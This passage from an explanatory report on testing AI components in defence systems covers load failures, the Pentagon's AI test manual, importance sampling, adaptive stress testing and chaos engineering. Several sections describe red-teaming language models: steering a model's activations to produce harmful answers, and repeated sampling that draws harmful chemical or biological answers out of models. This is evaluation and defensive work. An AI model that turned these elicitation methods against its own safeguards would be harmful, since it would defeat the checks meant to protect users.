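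The two models can also share the work. Checking all 400 requests with the smaller model takes 40% of the computer's time, which leaves enough for the large model to examine the 60 most suspicious ones. This reduces false alarms and catches some doubtful cases, but the large model never examines a request that the smaller one rates as harmless.

Conventional software has failed both closed and open. AWS's health checks failed closed in October 2025, when late checks led the system to withdraw working equipment. FirstEnergy's alarm software in effect failed open in 2003, because operators took its silence to mean that the grid was fine. Neither account mentions a learned component, but designers of AI components face the same choice between failing open and failing closed. Neither option is safe for air defence, since an unchecked object may be a missile or a returning jet. USS Gettysburg's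 rule that anything not positively identified as friendly was a target is a form of failing closed.

Delay can be as harmful as refusal. A model that needs two seconds per object and handles one at a time takes 40 seconds to label 20 objects, and the last label may come too late for the system to fire. If users or other programs repeat requests that have timed out, the filter can also enter a metastable failure, in which the repeated requests keep it overloaded after the original surge has ended.

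The Go experiments provide the best measurement of what happens when a system saves time by computing less. One adversary, trained against the program from the nine rounds of attack and defence, won 4% of games when that program used 4,096 visits per move and 81% when it used 512. Tseng and colleagues consider 64 visits enough for superhuman play, so a tester who tried the 512-visit setting against strong ordinary opponents would have found nothing wrong with it. The size of the effect varies a great deal, since even 10 million visits did not stop the ring attack against the undefended KataGo.

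Another common fallback is to restore an older version, which may also be risky. In the nine rounds, later adversaries could generally beat all earlier versions of the program. An operator who restores last year's model because the new one is misbehaving may therefore restore a weakness that attackers have since learned to use.

### The Pentagon's testing manual

The 2024 manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to missile defence among other systems, addresses many of these problems. Developers may see the examples used for training and ordinary testing, but the manual's most important rule requires testers to keep an independent set that developers never see. That set should resemble real operations, include erroneous inputs and conditions missing from the training data, and grow over time. Keeping it hidden prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, but the set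 cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of.

Test plans must state when and how often models are retrained, including during the tests, and what has to be tested again. After a system enters service, testers must support timely detection of changes in its data, automatic alerts, and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Survivability tests must include attempts to deceive the model and to corrupt its training data.

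The manual covers load in less detail. Testers must measure how quickly a system responds and how much work it can handle, and consider the effects of compressing a model to run on smaller equipment. The manual does not tell them to attack the system while it is overloaded or running a fallback model. It also does not require them to train a new attack against each new version, which is the test that every defence in the Go experiments failed.

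One of the methods it recommends, differential testing, compares the outputs of similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that this method can miss failures the programs share. The agreement among language models suggests that it would miss many of the failures they share.

The largest gap is that the manual explicitly excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, the method behind KataGo. The Pentagon intends to add them when test procedures mature. For now, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Most detectors probably use supervised learning, but the rules would not cover a component that learned to assign weapons by practising in a simulator.

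The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which appeared in February, covers testing while a system is still in development. In September the Department of Defense (2025) completed a similar guidebook for autonomous systems. Both give guidance on testing rather than results for particular weapons. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense office that produced the February guidebook, acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

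Following the manual takes people who understand both weapons and machine learning, and they have to build new test data and new attacks as the models change. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual, and less than six months later Hegseth ordered the office to shrink.

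## Methods that search for rare failures before deployment

Testers with little money and few staff cannot rely on chance to find rare failures. If a failure happens once in a million random runs of a simulator, they need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and about 100 million to measure its probability to within 10%. They may find the same failure in a few thousand runs if they steer each run towards conditions that make it more likely.

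*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) distinguishes finding a failure so that engineers can repair it from estimating how often the system fails. A search that finds many failures does not show that failures are common. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that edits questions until a language model makes unsupported claims. The search's success rate measures how vulnerable the model is under pressure, not how often users will see such claims.

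### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in a simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence fails only when jamming, a broken channel and a nearby friendly aircraft occur together. Each occurs independently in 1% of engagements, so the defence fails in one engagement in a million. If testers change the simulator so that each condition occurs in half of the runs, all three occur together in one run in eight, and 1,000 runs contain about 125 failures.

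Each of these failures must count for much less than one, because the altered simulator produces the fatal combination far more often than reality does. Its weight is the real probability of the combination divided by its probability in the simulator:

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.000008.$$

The estimate is then 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is the correct answer. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a run *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from *N* runs is

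$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failed runs}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

With 1,000 runs the typical error is about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need some 140 million runs to do as well.

But the result depends on the assumed 1%. If each condition instead occurs in 3% of engagements, the failure is 27 times as common. If the conditions tend to occur together, as they did on USS Gettysburg, multiplying the three percentages is wrong. More runs would not correct either mistake.

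Steering can also hide failures. Suppose the defence also fails once in a million engagements when none of the three conditions is present. The true rate is then about two in a million, but 1,000 altered runs would almost certainly contain no failure of this kind. The estimate would stay at one in a million, and engineers could not tell from its small calculated error that it was wrong. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the method needs many examples of failures to learn where to steer. It works best for failures that engineers already partly understand.

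Systems that make many decisions in a row are harder to steer towards failure, because the disturbance needed depends on what has happened so far. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, adjust how they sample disturbances as the system's state changes. On four test systems, their estimates of failure probability were more accurate than those from ordinary sampling or older forms of importance sampling.

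### Rare answers from language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried 313 harmful requests on several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely response. In 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With so many attempts, even a few false alarms from the automatic judge that classified the answers could inflate this figure, but they probably explain little of it, because another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 18% under the same judge.

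To avoid making 10,000 attempts, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the average difference to its activity as it wrote. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. For each answer, they divided its probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one to get the weight in the formula above.

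With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing one such answer. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, a much smaller reduction than in the invented example, where the testers knew exactly which conditions caused the failure.

Testers need access to the model's internals to use this method, and each estimate applies to one exact wording. Ordinary rewording, not meant to deceive the model, sometimes changed the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. The method can therefore reveal a rare bad answer to a known request, but not a dangerous request that nobody thought to try.

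Another approach, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. Testers keep the runs that came closest to failure and continue from those. If one run in ten passes each stage, the probability of failure over six stages is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, though no stage needs more than a few hundred runs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted this method to small language models. Their version was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but methods that tend to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily. For a defence system, an underestimate is usually the worse mistake because it can lead people to deploy an unsafe system.

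### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for failures in a simulator. The simulator in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contains the system's own software and a model of its surroundings. At each time step, the algorithm chooses the disturbances, which are random influences on those surroundings, such as the wind or the actions of other pilots. The simulator then moves forward one step and returns a score. Over thousands of runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances lead to failure.

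The score makes it look for failures that are also likely. Each step earns the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance. A run that ends in failure earns a fixed reward *R*, and a run that ends without one loses *d*, the distance by which it missed. A failed run therefore scores

$$R + \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t),$$

where *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ the state of the simulator. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most likely one. The penalty *d* lets the algorithm make progress before it has found any failure, because a narrow miss scores better than a wide one.

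Without the probabilities, the search would produce many useless results, because an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. Suppose one route to failure needs five ordinary events, each with a probability of 10%, and another needs a single one-in-a-million event. The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −11.5 for the first route and −13.8 for the second, so the search ranks the first route higher, as it is ten times as likely.

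The algorithm can work without access to the system's internal state. In Lee and colleagues' version, it chose only the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generator. It could return to a promising point in a simulation by replaying the same numbers.

### Near collisions in ACAS X

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and gave Lee and colleagues prototypes to test. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an alert. The pilots always obeyed alerts, responding five seconds after the first and usually three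 seconds after later ones.

The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft situations found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not an estimate of risk, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the algorithm chose the pilots' worst plausible moves. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly 20% lower than that of TCAS.

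Most of the near collisions needed several causes at once. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so that pilot's aircraft began climbing from below the other. In others, a pilot initially flew against the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft, which Lee and colleagues considered extremely rare in practice.

The search with three aircraft found a flaw in the system's design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. When a third is present, one aircraft can receive conflicting messages, and it normally stays level while the others go around it. In some of the near collisions, all three received conflicting messages and kept to the same climb rate, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working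 on it. The search found the flaw without being directed to it, but this is not evidence that it finds flaws experts have missed.

Searching with two aircraft could not have revealed this flaw. The algorithm could choose how the aircraft flew but could not add a third, so engineers had to decide to include one. Similarly, firing at one shell could not show how Sea Wolf would react when one contact became two.

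Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the algorithm when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, and the reverse search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. ACAS X gives its alerts later to avoid unnecessary ones, and in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents the alerts came too late.

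This kind of comparison suits software updates, where engineers want to know what a change has made worse. If testers had run the Patriot's old and new clock conversions side by side and used the algorithm to select the running time, they would have had a good chance of finding the shift in the range gate.

### Stress tests of ships and other systems

Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing beyond aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a search for errors in the software that predicts an aircraft's path. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists uses in driving simulators and with language models that plan actions, for which the search changes the prompt.

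A test with ships shows how easily testers can misread the results. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, let an algorithm steer two ships around a third, which had a collision-avoidance system:

| System on the third ship | Training of the attacking algorithm | Collisions in 100 traffic situations |
|---|---|---|
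| Turns to starboard | Against this system | 68 |
| Turns to port | Only against the starboard version | 19 |
| Either version | Further training against both | 55 |

The third row shows that turning to port looked much safer in the first two rows because the attacker had not been trained against it. A low number of failures can therefore mean that the system is good or that the search is bad. In the Go experiments, defended programs also looked safe until researchers trained a new adversary. Repeating the training takes a lot of computing time, though. With the most successful algorithm, Sitorus and colleagues needed an average of 5.4 days on 64 processor cores for each run.

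The algorithm was scored on the same 100 situations it had trained on, so it might do worse in unfamiliar traffic. It earned points for steering towards an interception, and the only incentive for realistic ship behaviour was a penalty for abrupt turns. The collisions show what a hostile or very careless crew could cause, but they provide little evidence of how often accidents happen at sea.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

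A developer may test a language model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict harmful behaviour at the larger scale from the smaller test. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour, even when the behaviour is too rare to appear in a few attempts. They can often calculate this probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any given text.

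They then look only at the most dangerous requests in the sample. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that the worst one in *n* requests reaches. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximum values, the largest values in many kinds of distribution follow a simple pattern. Here it takes the form

$$-\ln p(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are constants. The method fits them to the ten most dangerous requests and extends the line. In this invented example, −ln *p* halves with every tenfold increase in *n*:

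| Worst one request in | −ln *p* | Probability of harmful behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test requests would be likely to produce the behaviour in a single attempt, but the forecast is that 100,000 user requests will probably include one that produces it in about one in seven attempts.

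Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

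The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least

$$\frac{1.7 - 0.72 \times 1}{0.28} = 3.5$$

orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even such errors could be small in absolute terms. As a rough warning that a risk will grow with use, the method is valuable. It is too imprecise to certify that a model meets a strict limit.

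The forecast also assumes that users' requests resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ, and acknowledged that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that the straight line fits only some distributions, and that the forecast can be far too low if a kind of task is too rare to appear in the sample. A kind of task that makes up one request in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, but about ten such requests will arrive among 100,000. Peak demand could easily be this rare in an automated defence's sample, and a line fitted to calm conditions would not reveal the failures it causes.

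Developers can also replay realistic use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes OpenAI's simulation of how people will use a model, which measures common problems but is less precise for very rare ones. The paper's own method searches for requests that make models use extreme amounts of computing, and estimates how often this would happen under a chosen mix of requests. It was tested on ten open models and two leading commercial ones. The method is useful for finding requests that could overload an AI filter, but its estimate again depends on the chosen mix.

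### Causing faults in live systems

Engineers usually inject faults in a laboratory to see whether the rest of the system keeps working, but some internet companies do it while customers are using the service, a practice they call chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by engineers at the video streaming company Netflix, describes a program named Chaos Monkey that switches off randomly chosen servers. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes a later Netflix system that makes a service respond slowly or return errors. Producing these two symptoms can simulate many problems, such as faulty new software or a shortage of memory.

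Live experiments use real customers' traffic and include connections between programs that nobody thought to model. They are good at revealing a backup that does not start or a dependency that a service's engineers did not know about. Artificially delaying one Enactor might have exposed the race condition in Amazon's address system.

Chaos engineering experiments can lose data or harm customers, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) warns. Some companies therefore hold planned exercises called GameDays, with engineers standing by, according to *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014). The usual principles, listed in *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020), include predicting the effect, copying faults that have happened and keeping the side effects small.

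Small fault-injection experiments can miss a metastable failure. The database in the earlier example could handle 300 queries a second and normally received 280. If engineers delay 1% of queries, the repeated queries raise the load to about 283, and the experiment passes. A fault that delays every query raises the load to 560. Switching off one random server shows that the system can survive an independent failure, but not that it can survive losing something all the servers share. Experiments that copy past faults also leave out faults that have never happened.

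A missile battery's crew can disconnect a radar or data link during an exercise, but can hardly do so when expecting an attack. Such a test could have shown whether Gettysburg's crew would notice that IFF had become unreliable.

### Long endurance runs

An endurance run keeps the system on for at least as long as anyone might use it. It can reveal errors that build up, such as the Patriot's clock error, and programs that gradually fill the memory. The Patriot Project Office introduced such a test after Dhahran.

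Total test hours can be misleading when a fault grows with running time. If a fault is equally likely to appear in any hour, testing 1,000 systems for one hour each provides as much evidence as testing one system for 1,000 hours. But the Patriot's range gate shifted further the longer the system ran, so 1,000 Patriots tested for an hour each would all have had a harmless shift of 7 metres.

Engineers who suspect a clock fault can save time by starting the clock at a high value, as if the system had already run for four days. This works only for a cause they have thought of, and it leaves out the heat, wear and tired operators of a real run. But engineers learn little about heavy load from a long run in calm conditions, as the alarm failure before the 2003 blackout showed. A better test would keep the system running for days and then simulate a large attack.

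### Exercises against a free-playing opponent

In a free-play exercise, the attackers try to win and may use any tactic within the safety rules, rather than following a script. This can expose weaknesses in how equipment, procedures and crews work together. Opponents who knew the limits of HMS Coventry's radar would have had good reason to approach from behind land, as the Argentine pilots did. Repeated mock attacks might also have taught the two British crews to keep their ships out of each other's line of fire.

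A few exercises cannot measure a failure rate. If no attack succeeds in five exercises, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is still about 45%, even if the exercises perfectly resemble war. The team playing the enemy may also lack the enemy's weapons or think too much like the defenders. Safety rules can forbid the low flying or jamming that a real attacker would use.

Computer opponents can practise far more often than human ones, as the adversaries trained against Go programs did. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, recommends adapting automated searches from civilian driving tests to military drones. It argues that testing only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present. That is slightly too strong, since a model that fails in normal conditions is unlikely to do better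 under attack, but passing is only weak evidence. The paper lists jamming, false signals and the loss of sensors as next steps, so the most distinctly military part of the work remains to be done.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated search can only find failures that arise from interactions the simulator models. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft noise-free sensors, so their search could not have found encounters that went wrong because of sensor errors. Real sensors are less reliable. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), FAA guidance acknowledges that both generations of the collision-avoidance system can issue false alerts, and that an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat.

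Better searching does not reduce the risk from interactions missing from the simulator. Suppose engineers repair every failure they find until the simulated rate is one failure per million uses. If the missing interactions cause another 100 failures per million uses, the true rate is 101 per million, and further searching can remove at most one of them. Comparing the simulator with recordings from real use can reveal some of what is missing, which is another reason to fit recorders.

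An opponent makes the search harder because the probability of an attack depends on what the opponent expects to gain. In air traffic, the search can reasonably avoid sudden dives towards another aircraft, since pilots almost never make them. But an attacking pilot might dive because the defence handles it badly. Against an opponent, testers should therefore replace the likelihood score with limits on what the attacker can physically do and afford. They still have to guess those limits, and a new weapon can make the guess wrong.
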